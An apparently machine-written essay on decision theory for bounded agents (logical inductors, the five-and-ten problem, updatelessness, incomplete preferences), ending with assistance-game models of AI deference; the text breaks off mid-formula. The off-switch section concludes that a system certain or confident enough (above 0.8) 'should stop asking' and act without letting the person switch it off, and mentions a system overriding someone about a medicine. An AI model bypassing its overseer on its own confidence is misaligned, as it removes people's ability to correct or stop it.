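A calculation is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. The bet is worth taking when the claim's probability is above 0.3. Suppose a quick check would move the probability from 0.25 to either 0.6 or 0.1. The average must stay at 0.25, so the chance of moving up is 30 per cent. At 0.6 the bet would be worth $3, so the check is worth 0.3 × $3 = $0.90. A check that could only move the probability to 0.28 or 0.22 is worth nothing, because the agent would decline the bet either way.

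These sums assume that the agent knows roughly how long the calculation will take, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs. The sums also assume that the agent's probabilities obey the usual laws, for instance that its probability after the check will average 0.25, but a finite agent's estimates may break these laws.

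Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation. If it costs more than $1.75 to decide whether to compute the digits, the agent would do better to decline the bet without thinking about it. But the agent can't know this without some thought, and it would then have to decide how much thought to give that question, and so on. In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished "type I", or perfect, rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Herbert Simon studied agents that stop as soon as they find an option that meets a preset standard. This avoids the regress but doesn't settle where to set the standard.

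In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs instead of single decisions. They call a program boundedly optimal if no other program within the same computational limits would do better. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer object that this moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who will generally find it hard to identify the best program.

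### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may need to reason about facts that do not depend on its bets, such as the digits of π, and also about its own choice, which is the output of a computation it has not finished. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It should take the $10, but some reasonable-looking programs take the $5.

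Suppose the agent looks for proofs about its own program. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of φ, and otherwise takes the $10. It then reasons its way to the $5 as follows:

1. If φ has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
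3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
4. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The axioms can prove this, because it follows from how the program works.
5. Löb's theorem, which Levine uses to show that two programs can cooperate, states that if the axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", they also prove φ.
6. The program therefore finds a proof of φ and takes the $5.

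Every step is valid, and φ is true. But its second half is true only because the agent does not take the $10 note, so it is a mistake to read it as a statement about what the agent would have got by taking that note.

The problem remains when probabilities replace proofs. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that gets its expectations from a logical inductor's prices. The agent takes the $5 if it expects a higher payoff given that it takes the $5 than given that it takes the $10. Traders influence these expectations with conditional bets, which neither make nor lose money if the condition is false. For example, a trader can buy a share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" and pay for it by selling shares in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

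A false belief about the $10 note can then last forever:

1. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth. Its conditional bets hold the expected payoff at about $5 for the $5 note and about $0 for the $10 note.
2. The agent compares the two figures and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the trader's bets about that note were accurate and cost it nothing.
4. The bets about the $10 note have no effect, because the agent did not take it.
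5. The trader still has its wealth the next day, and makes the same bets again.

A trader that knew the value of the $10 note could not profit from it, because its own bets about the note would have no effect either. It would never become rich enough to correct the price. The agent never observes what would have followed from an action it did not take, which is Garrabrant's first obstacle.

The argument shows only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the $5. If the wealthiest trader bet accurately on both notes, the agent would take the $10. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat defends using a worst case on the ground that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. He also points out that a logical inductor would get this example right if its prices always respected simple logical relations and it assigned probability 1 to everything already proved.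 But that works because the payoffs are easy to prove. The obstacle matters most when an agent can't prove the results of its actions and has to generalise from experience.

### Forced exploration

The obvious repair is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose market probability is below some small number ε. If the probability of taking the $10 fell below ε, the agent would take the $10, and the wealthy trader would lose its bets about that note. The agent then learns to take the $10 in all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

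The corresponding fix for proofs is the "chicken rule", under which a program immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. This blocks the argument at its first step, because a program with a proof of φ might still take the $10 under the rule. The program cannot rule this out from its axioms without proving that they are consistent.

Exploration is dangerous if some actions are disastrous. If an agent has a ruinous option at every decision and explores it with a probability of one in a thousand, it has a 63 per cent chance of taking such an option at least once in its first thousand decisions.

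Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action may have different effects when the agent explores than when it chooses deliberately, particularly if someone is trying to predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if an accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but agents that take only the opaque box usually end up richer.

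In Garrabrant's version, the market is the predictor. The agent gets the note it takes plus $100 times the market's probability, p, that it will take the $5. Its payoff is therefore

5 + 100p for the $5 note, or 10 + 100p for the $10 note.

If the agent took the $5 in 99 per cent of cases, p would be about 0.99 and it would usually get $104. If it took the $10 that often, it would usually get $11. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so p is the same whether or not it does. The agent therefore learns from exploring that the $10 note is always worth $5 more, so it settles on that note and misses the larger payoff.

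Exploration also undermines cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the agent plays against an equally powerful opponent that tries to predict its move and copy it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent fails to predict the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, which leaves both worse off than when they cooperated.

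### Choosing as if a fact were still unknown

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns what an agent should do with facts it has already learned. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a simple case called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

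(1/2 × −10) + (1/2 × 100) = $45.

An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay once it sees heads, because paying can then only lose it money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to commit to paying. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the need for this commitment. The agent keeps its initial probabilities and uses them to choose a policy, which specifies an action for each possible observation.

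Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The policy of paying when the digit is odd is still worth $45 to an agent that has not computed the digit. To follow that policy after computing it, the agent would have to act as if it did not know the answer, although only one answer is logically possible. Researchers call this logical updatelessness, and nobody knows how to combine it with a realistic account of logical uncertainty.

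Garrabrant gives an example in which the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a very powerful predictor does not. The agent takes the $5 or the $10 as before. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. With an accurate predictor, its four policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
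|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that learns the bit before choosing takes the $10 whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, the prediction earns the agent nothing. If the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. It therefore averages $10, while a better policy would average $57.50.

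The set-up is contrived, but Garrabrant thinks the same pattern is common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have one. Poker players have to play weak hands in a way that conceals strong ones. An agent that cannot reason like this will want to replace its way of making decisions, which makes its later behaviour harder to predict.

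Returning to its earlier probabilities wouldn't solve the agent's problem, because a logical inductor has no fixed starting point that leaves out the fact in question but still lets the agent reason well. On day 10, the market price of the claim that the 10^100th binary digit of π is 0 might be about 1/2. By day 10^100, the price will be close to 0 or 1, even if the agent asks only what follows from the same axioms, because traders will have computed the digit by then. The agent can't then use the market to find out what the prices would have been if the digit had been different. It could go back to the day-10 prices, but those don't reflect most of what it has since learned about the consequences of its policies.

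Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls the missing object a thin logical prior. It should be easy enough to compute that refining it does not implicitly add new logical facts. It should also contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them, and it should let the agent benefit from later computations. These requirements conflict, because working out a policy's consequences usually means learning logical facts.

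A simpler proposal is a "small" prior, a limited set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. Such an agent would have no reason to change its plan. But Benson-Tilsen objects that we could predict little about it, except that it does whatever seemed best when it computed those beliefs. Universal inductors, a variant that does not refer to logic explicitly, fail because their traders still learn logical facts irreversibly. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that the right prior may depend partly on human judgement rather than on mathematics alone.

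### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimating what untaken actions would have yielded. Their agents face a series of decisions and learn only from the rewards they receive, which lie between 0 and 1. One reason for this approach is that no logically omniscient agent can consistently make the following decision. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the first option, the second is worth more, so it should switch. If it knows it will take the second, that option gives 0, so it should switch back.

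In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and states the reward it should bring, which they call its promise. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- No overestimation: the average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far has a limit of at most zero, or at least does not stay above any positive number.
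- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the total of (reward − promise) over these tests must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

This applies to the opening bet if the agent faces it in every round with new digits. An agent that starts each round with $3 ends it with $3 if it declines, and with $10 or nothing if it bets. Dividing by 10 gives a certain reward of 0.3 for declining and an average of 0.25 for betting. Consider a hypothesis that recommends declining and promises 0.3. Declining always yields that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.3 from some round on. Since it must not overestimate, its rewards must also average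 at least 0.3, which requires declining in nearly every round.

If the bet cost $2, declining would bring 0.2. A hypothesis that recommends betting and promises 0.24 would bring 0.25 on average when tested, so its record would improve by about 0.01 per test and the agent could not keep rejecting it. The same is true of any promise below 0.25, so the agent would learn to bet.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for pseudo-random rewards in general. Suppose nobody with the agent's computing power can pick out rounds in which an option's average reward differs from its stated means. If those means are easy to compute, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as their average. The agent does not need to start with the right probability for the digits.

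The criterion also solves the five-and-ten problem. If we score the notes at 0.5 and 1, an agent that always took the $5 could not keep estimating its reward at 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts a reward of 1 would exceed that estimate in every round, so the agent would have to test it, and it would pass every test. A hypothesis that predicts a low reward for the $10 could not prevent these tests, whereas the wealthy trader's bets could. By similar reasoning, the agent learns to take the certain 0.5 in the paradoxical decision and only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

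The result about Newcomb's problem holds only if taking the opaque box pays off whenever the agent does it, including during tests. It does not cover Garrabrant's version, in which the market cannot foresee exploration. In that version, an agent that had settled on the $10 would get little from an unexpected test of the $5, and could keep rejecting hypotheses that predicted the larger payoff.

### An auction between hypotheses

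A program can meet the criterion by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money.

Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it eventually has enough for another test. But the combined allowance for each round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's average overestimate from staying above zero.

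This can take a very long time. Under that schedule, the tenth hypothesis receives a hundredth of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so it would need about 10^43 rounds before it could bid 1 from its allowance alone. Other schedules could be faster, but neither this criterion nor the logical induction criterion sets a deadline.

The agent must also use more computation than the hypotheses it considers. If it ran within the same time limit, one of the hypotheses could predict its choice, recommend a different option and estimate a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that some extra time is unavoidable if the agent keeps facing real choices and estimating rewards below 1.

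### Games between learning agents

When two such agents play a game repeatedly, each is part of the other's environment. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each eventually gets at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of agents that meet the criterion will come as close to that pattern as we like.

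Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. Two agents could nevertheless cooperate almost always, with each estimating a reward of 0.5. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1, each agent would have to test it because the prediction exceeds its estimate. In the proof, the agents coordinate their rare tests so that both defect in the same round. Each then gets 0.3 instead of 1 and has grounds to reject the hypothesis.

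This result shows that learning agents can avoid ending in mutual defection, which is inevitable under some standard theories of learning. It does not show that two separately designed agents would coordinate their tests in this way, and the same theorem allows many less attractive patterns of play.

Those theories often require an agent to minimise regret, which is the difference between its reward and the reward another option would have given. In the paradoxical decision, an agent that does not randomise has a regret of at least 0.5 in every round. Randomising would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on it. They also show that minimising regret can lower an agent's reward. In a version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one option gives a reward of 0.75, when the alternative would have given 1. If the agent always takes the alternative, the predictor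 expects this and both options give only 0.25. The agent then has no regret, so an agent that minimises regret would choose this policy despite its lower reward.

Exploration remains dangerous even when the agent tests hypotheses, because if a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous action, the agent must eventually try that action. The criterion is also myopic, since it concerns the reward in the current round and ignores effects on later decisions. It also does not require an agent to choose as if it had not yet learned a logical fact.

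### Progress on updateless agents since 2023

More recent work has made some progress on updatelessness, mostly by setting logical uncertainty aside. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to modify itself. If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its payoffs depend only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no realistic agent could settle every future decision in a single calculation.

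An agent that chooses each action separately is more realistic, but its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red, although green both times would earn more. To prove their theorem for such agents, Demski and colleagues first assume that these failures never happen, which they admit is a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for weaker conditions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

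An unsigned later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to extend the theorem to agents that are not logically omniscient by combining it with bounded inductive rationality. It argues that the agent's estimation errors add up without growing at each step, so its average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero. One version requires assumptions about how the agent's decisions depend on each other. Another drops those assumptions but requires the agent to commit to trying every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely, which brings back the losses from exploration. Other researchers would need to check the proofs before relying on them.

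The original problem remains open. In *Seeking Collaborators*, written in late 2024, Demski reported only a limited result of this kind for decision theories based on logical induction, and said his work with Martin Soto on logically uncertain updatelessness was still unpublished. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he has since given the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. He now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second.

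## Modelling an agent with both limits

A realistic agent leaves some options unranked and does not see everything that follows from its beliefs. The theories described so far mostly allow for one of these limits but not the other. Petersen's theorems about avoiding losses assume probabilities that obey the usual laws, and a logical inductor sets a single price for each claim, so whether a bet is worth taking is never in doubt. Predictions about an agent with both limits are therefore mostly extrapolations from theories of simpler agents.

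### Gaps that more computing would close

Suppose an agent must choose between two delivery schedules for a vaccine and cares only about how many doses arrive. Each total follows from facts it already has, but the calculation takes an hour. Before the calculation is done, if the agent has only a rough idea of the totals, it may have no preference between the schedules, and one extra dose wouldn't change that. This would count as a preferential gap under the small-improvement test, even though the agent has only one goal and the calculation will show which schedule serves it better. By contrast, an agent that cannot rank A, at (10, 2), against B, at (3, 9), already knows both scores and has nothing left to calculate.

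In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) draw a related distinction. Someone renting a car may be unable to choose between one that is easy to park and one that is comfortable on long trips, partly because she doesn't know how much she will drive. She may also be unable to choose between steak and lobster at a familiar restaurant, even though she knows exactly what both are like. Gilboa and colleagues think it is often unnatural to describe the restaurant choice as uncertainty about which dish would make her happier.

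We could try to tell the two kinds of gap apart by giving the agent more computing time but no new observations, though this method is untested. If the gap closes, the agent may have found a fact, such as that one schedule delivers 40 more doses, or it may have settled on a way to weigh two goods. If the agent is a computer program, we could run several copies that calculate in different orders. The copies should agree if they are finding a fact, but may disagree if each is settling on a weighting.

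The test is less informative if the gap stays open. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks whether you would rather lose your hearing or your ability to walk. Many people have no clear preference even after long reflection, and adding £10 to one option doesn't give them one. The gap looks lasting, but another hour of thought might close it. No general method can determine how much computing is enough, for the same reason that no program can calculate when a logical inductor's prices will settle.

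More computing can also create a gap in an agent's preferences. In a variant of Hare's case of two opaque boxes, a distant binary digit of π replaces the coin toss. Before it computes the digit, the agent in the running example prefers the right box, with expected scores of (7.5, 6.5), to the left one, with (6.5, 5.5). Once it knows the digit, it knows what both boxes contain and has no preference between them. If it would then pick at random, its expected scores before computing are (7, 6), which is worse than taking the right box without computing the digit. An expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose from a free calculation unless someone else's behaviour depends on that calculation. The agent with gaps can avoid the loss by deciding in advance to take the right box whatever the digit is.

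### A range of probabilities for an unproved claim

An agent may be unable to give an unproved claim a single probability. Consider again a bet that costs $3 and pays $10 if a claim is true, and suppose the agent can only place the claim's probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The expected gain then lies between

(0.2 × 10) − 3 = −1 and (0.4 × 10) − 3 = 1.

If the agent prefers an option only when every probability in the range favours it, as in Bewley's model, it cannot rank taking the bet against declining it. The agent is not indifferent, because lowering the price by 50 cents would not make it prefer the bet. The expected gain would then range from −$0.50 to $1.50.

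Suppose the claim is that a slow program returns 0 on every input, and the agent knows that if the claim is false, the program returns 0 on exactly half of its inputs. The agent can run the program on one random input. Any result other than 0 refutes the claim, while a 0 doubles the odds in its favour:

| Starting probability | After one 0 | After two 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

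The bet is worth taking when the probability is above 0.3, so a single run closes the gap either way. But the agent may not be able to tell whether the run is worth its cost. If the starting probability is p, the chance of a 0 is (1 + p)/2, and the plan to bet only after a 0 has an expected gain of

10p − 3(1 + p)/2 = 8.5p − 1.5,

before the cost of the run. This is $0.20 when p is 0.2 and $1.90 when p is 0.4. At a price below 20 cents, the agent prefers the run to declining the bet. At a price of $1, it cannot rank the run against declining or against betting at once. The gap between two actions has become a gap about whether to calculate.

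Ranges also make an agent harder to build. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that updating a set of probability functions generally takes more computation than updating one, so the model is less realistic in this respect. Even a single function may need over a quadrillion numbers to cover every combination of 50 independent propositions.

A very wide range may never narrow. The textbook's example is an urn with two balls, one white and the other either white or red. Someone with no opinion about the second ball allows every probability that it is white. She repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, but however many white balls she sees, her range stays the same. An agent that allowed every probability between 0 and 1 for the claim about the program would have the same problem. After any number of 0s, some starting probabilities would still be low enough to make the bet look bad,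 so the gap would wrongly appear permanent under the computing test. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 does not have this problem, because ten 0s would raise every probability in it above 0.99.

Logical induction could supply the ranges. Two logical inductors that list their traders in different orders may price the same claim differently, and an agent could prefer a bet only when it is favourable at the prices of every inductor in some finite set. If the axioms prove the claim, all the prices approach 1 and the range closes, but if the axioms neither prove nor refute it, the prices may settle at different levels and leave a range. This construction extrapolates from Garrabrant and colleagues' convergence theorem, which gives no bound on how long the prices take to converge.

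### A defensible ranking and a complete one

An agent that cannot rank taking the bet against declining it still has to do one or the other. Gilboa and colleagues model such an agent with two preference relations. The first, which they call objectively rational, may be incomplete. It contains the preferences that the agent could convince any reasonable person are right, given the agent's goals. The second, which they call subjectively rational, is complete and determines what the agent does. It contains the preferences that nobody could convince the agent are wrong.

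They compare the first relation to criminal law, where a court acquits unless there is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The second is closer to civil law, where a court has no obvious default and must decide for one side even on weaker grounds.

Both relations are transitive, and both rank all options whose outcomes do not depend on unknown facts. The first also satisfies Independence, while the second satisfies it only for mixtures with such sure options. Two further axioms connect them:

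- Consistency: if the first relation ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the second.
- Caution: if the first relation does not rank an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, the second ranks the sure one at least as high as the uncertain one.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the axioms hold if and only if a single utility function and a single set of probability functions represent both relations. Under the first relation, one option is at least as good as another only if every probability function in the set agrees that it is. The second relation ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The $3 bet has a lowest expected gain of −$1, so the agent declines it, but the agent would accept the bet at any price below $2.

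Gilboa and colleagues developed the model for uncertainty about the world. To apply it to mathematics, we would have to add impossible states in which a true mathematical claim is false, because such a claim is true in every possible state. Otherwise the model suits a limited reasoner well. Gilboa and colleagues read the condition in Caution as the absence of a proof that the uncertain option is at least as good as the certain one. In practice, the decision maker and her adviser have then derived every preference they can. If the uncertainty is about an unproved claim, they may instead have run out of time, and the first relation may change when they resume.

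Their definition of rationality also allows for limited computing power. They call behaviour irrational if the person would be embarrassed by an analysis of it or would want to change it. Chess players are rarely embarrassed by imperfect play, because they cannot work out the best moves. But a player advised by a strong chess program could see her mistake and correct it. Whether behaviour is irrational by this definition therefore depends partly on how much computing the adviser can do.

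Caution can make an agent very timid. Gilboa and colleagues describe an option that pays 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount. If the decision maker has no information about the states, the worst-case rule makes her choose a certain payoff of zero instead. A limited reasoner that followed this rule might refuse almost any action whose success depended on an unchecked calculation. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental but offer Caution only as an example. An agent could instead choose one probability from the range and maximise expected utility. If it chose 0.35, it would value the bet at 50 cents and take it. Its actions would look like those of an agent with complete preferences, but we could still tell from the first relation which of them it could defend.

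Judging bets one at a time can also make an agent miss a sure gain. Suppose a second bet costs $6.50 and pays $10 if the claim is false. Its expected gain lies between −$0.50 and $1.50, so the cautious agent declines it too. But the two bets together cost $9.50, and exactly one will pay $10. By declining both, the agent misses a guaranteed gain of $0.50, which it could have found without knowing whether the claim was true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a similar pair of bets to argue against the view that an agent may take or leave any bet whose expected gain is positive under some of the agent's probabilities and negative under others.

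### When the agent cannot work out its plans

The agent can judge the two bets together only if it knows that the second is coming. Petersen's rule for avoiding losses also requires the agent to compare its available plans, and there may be too many to compare. If the agent can accept or refuse each of fifty offers, there are more than a quadrillion possible sequences of answers.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes agents that know the structure of their future choices, agents that assign a probability to each possible structure, and agents that have never considered some of the possible structures. An agent that has the program generating its future offers, but cannot run it in time, does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The program determines the structure, but the agent may have no reliable probabilities for the possible structures and may not have thought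 of the right one.

Petersen's guarantee that an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss should still hold under logical uncertainty, because its proof requires no knowledge of the future. If the agent trades only when it must, each trade brings something it prefers, so a series of trades cannot leave it with something worse than it started with. But the agent must still know what its current options would give it. If it misjudges them because it has not finished a calculation, even a trade it prefers may leave it worse off.

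The stronger guarantee, against every sure loss, requires the agent to compare plans. Thornley's rule against taking something worse than an option already turned down requires only memory, but it can forbid every available option if the agent does not foresee its choices. Suppose an agent swaps A+ for B, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A and A−, at (9, 1). The rule forbids both because they are worse than the A+ the agent gave up.

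An agent with complete preferences may still take a sure loss. If its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, it may overpay for shares in both. Even a logical inductor can make such mistakes on a particular day, so it would be unrealistic to expect an agent with both limits to avoid every sure loss from the first day.

The gaps in the agent's preferences may be more robust than its plans. Petersen's limit on trammelling applies to agents that do not foresee their later choices. If those choices involve no new options, the agent's preferences do not become more complete.

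### Preferences over events instead of whole worlds

An agent with limited computing power may also be unable to calculate the utility of a complete outcome. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that it does not need to. He rejects what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to any complete physical description of the world. On this view, an agent that cared about beauty would need a function that could find beauty in a list of particles.

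Computability also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can describe each world by an endless string of digits, with a 1 for any day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility can read only finitely many digits before it returns a value. If those digits are all 0, they don't determine whether the agent presses the button later or never does.

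Demski instead uses a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events it can describe. An event need not be a set of complete worlds. The values must be consistent when the agent divides an event E by whether some other event A also happens:

U(E) = [U(E and A) × Pr(E and A) + U(E and not A) × Pr(E and not A)] / Pr(E).

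In the button example, suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The value of its situation starts at 0. After one day without pressing, the probability that it ever will falls to 1/3, and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the value is −6. Each update is easy to compute, although no program can compute the utility of every world. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent should press it immediately.

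Demski's preferred version replaces fixed probabilities with logical induction. The agent then has no utility function, only estimates of value that it revises in ways no efficient trader can exploit. He concedes that this does not guarantee good behaviour. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would probably press it eventually, since no finite number of days would prove that belief wrong.

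A critical review published with Demski's essay objects that values for events can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone chooses a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Any given day is easy to simulate, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. A logical inductor could still estimate it each day, but the estimates need not converge to the right answer.

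The reviewer agrees that an agent's values should not depend on a complete theory of physics, but thinks a utility function can meet this requirement. One proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the utility function and changes how the agent calculates expectations. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and points out that Demski does not specify the language in which the agent describes events or how observations change the values of those events. These are fair criticisms of the essay as a theory of agents, but they do not undermine its narrower point that an agent can sometimes compare its options even when it cannot evaluate a whole world.

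Jeffrey's framework can also accommodate preferential gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* relies on a 2017 theorem by Bradley that represents incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function over events. But the probability functions obey the usual laws, so Bradley's agent is still certain of every logical truth. To cover both limits, a theorist would have to replace these functions with estimates a finite agent could compute, and then work out which losses the agent could still avoid.

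## Learning from people who cannot rank their options

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf has to learn what she wants, usually from her choices. If it assumes that she has a complete ranking of her options, it will infer one from those choices whether or not she has one, and it may then act on comparisons that she never made.

### The assistance game

Researchers model this situation as an assistance game. A person and an AI system share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. In the simplest version, the system has identified an act that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the act or switches the system off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this version in 2017 and called it the off-switch game.

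Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the person decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time. If the system is certain that the act is worth +1 to her, acting gives 1. Deferring gives only

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8,

because she will wrongly block the act one time in five. The system should therefore act without asking.

Now suppose the system thinks the act is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 1, so acting is still worth 1. But if the system defers, she will allow a good act 80 per cent of the time and a bad one only 20 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth

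(0.6 × 0.8 × 5) + (0.4 × 0.2 × −5) = 2.0.

The system should let her decide even though it knows she makes mistakes, because she knows something about her preferences that it does not.

This reason to defer disappears as the system learns. If it assigns probability q to the act being good, acting is worth 10q − 5 and deferring is worth 5q − 1. Once q is above 0.8, the system expects a better result from its own judgement than from hers, so it should stop asking. A system that is wrongly confident that the act is good will also stop asking.

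### Learning her preferences before deciding

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon add the learning to the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They treat it as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts:

1. Chance determines the person's utility function and the random errors in her choices.
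2. She sends the system a message, which is a set of choices between acts.
3. The system uses the message to update its beliefs about her utility function.
4. It acts, does nothing or defers.
5. If it defers, she allows the act or switches the system off.

In their main model of her errors, she picks act x over act y with probability

Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 × σ)),

where u is her utility function, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of her errors. If σ is 1, she picks the worse act about 24 per cent of the time when the two differ by 1, but only about 0.02 per cent of the time when they differ by 5. Her mistakes mostly concern acts that hardly matter, so deferring to her is safer than the fixed error rate of 20 per cent suggests.

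Benavoli and colleagues prove the following results:

| | System certain of her utilities | System uncertain of her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring may be optimal, depending on her errors and the system's uncertainty |

A person who never errs always takes the better option, so the system can't do better by deciding for her. If she sometimes errs, the system will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her utilities, but that uncertainty isn't always enough to make it defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a system should estimate how unsure it is about her utilities rather than rely on a single best guess.

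A simulation illustrated this with 1,000 people, each with one utility function, who sent the system 30 noisy choices. A system that kept only its best guess never deferred. Three systems that tracked their uncertainty, each with a different approximation, sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. This follows from the theorem, so the simulation mainly shows that rough estimates of uncertainty are good enough in this setting. It does not test whether the model describes real people.

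The results also assume that the person and the system agree about the facts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that the guarantees can fail when the two disagree. For example, a system that thinks a medicine is safe may override someone who thinks it is dangerous, even if it knows exactly how much she values her health.

### How forced choices make a rational person look irrational

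Developers often train language models on choices of this kind. They show people two answers to a question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict the choices and use it to adjust the language model. The people usually have to pick one answer, even if they cannot rank the two.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that this can make a fully rational person look as if she makes mistakes. Suppose she has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. When she has to choose between options that she cannot rank, she compares them by the weighted average

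w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂,

but the weight w varies a little from one choice to the next around an average of t. If the variation is small, with standard deviation τ, she picks x over y with a probability of about

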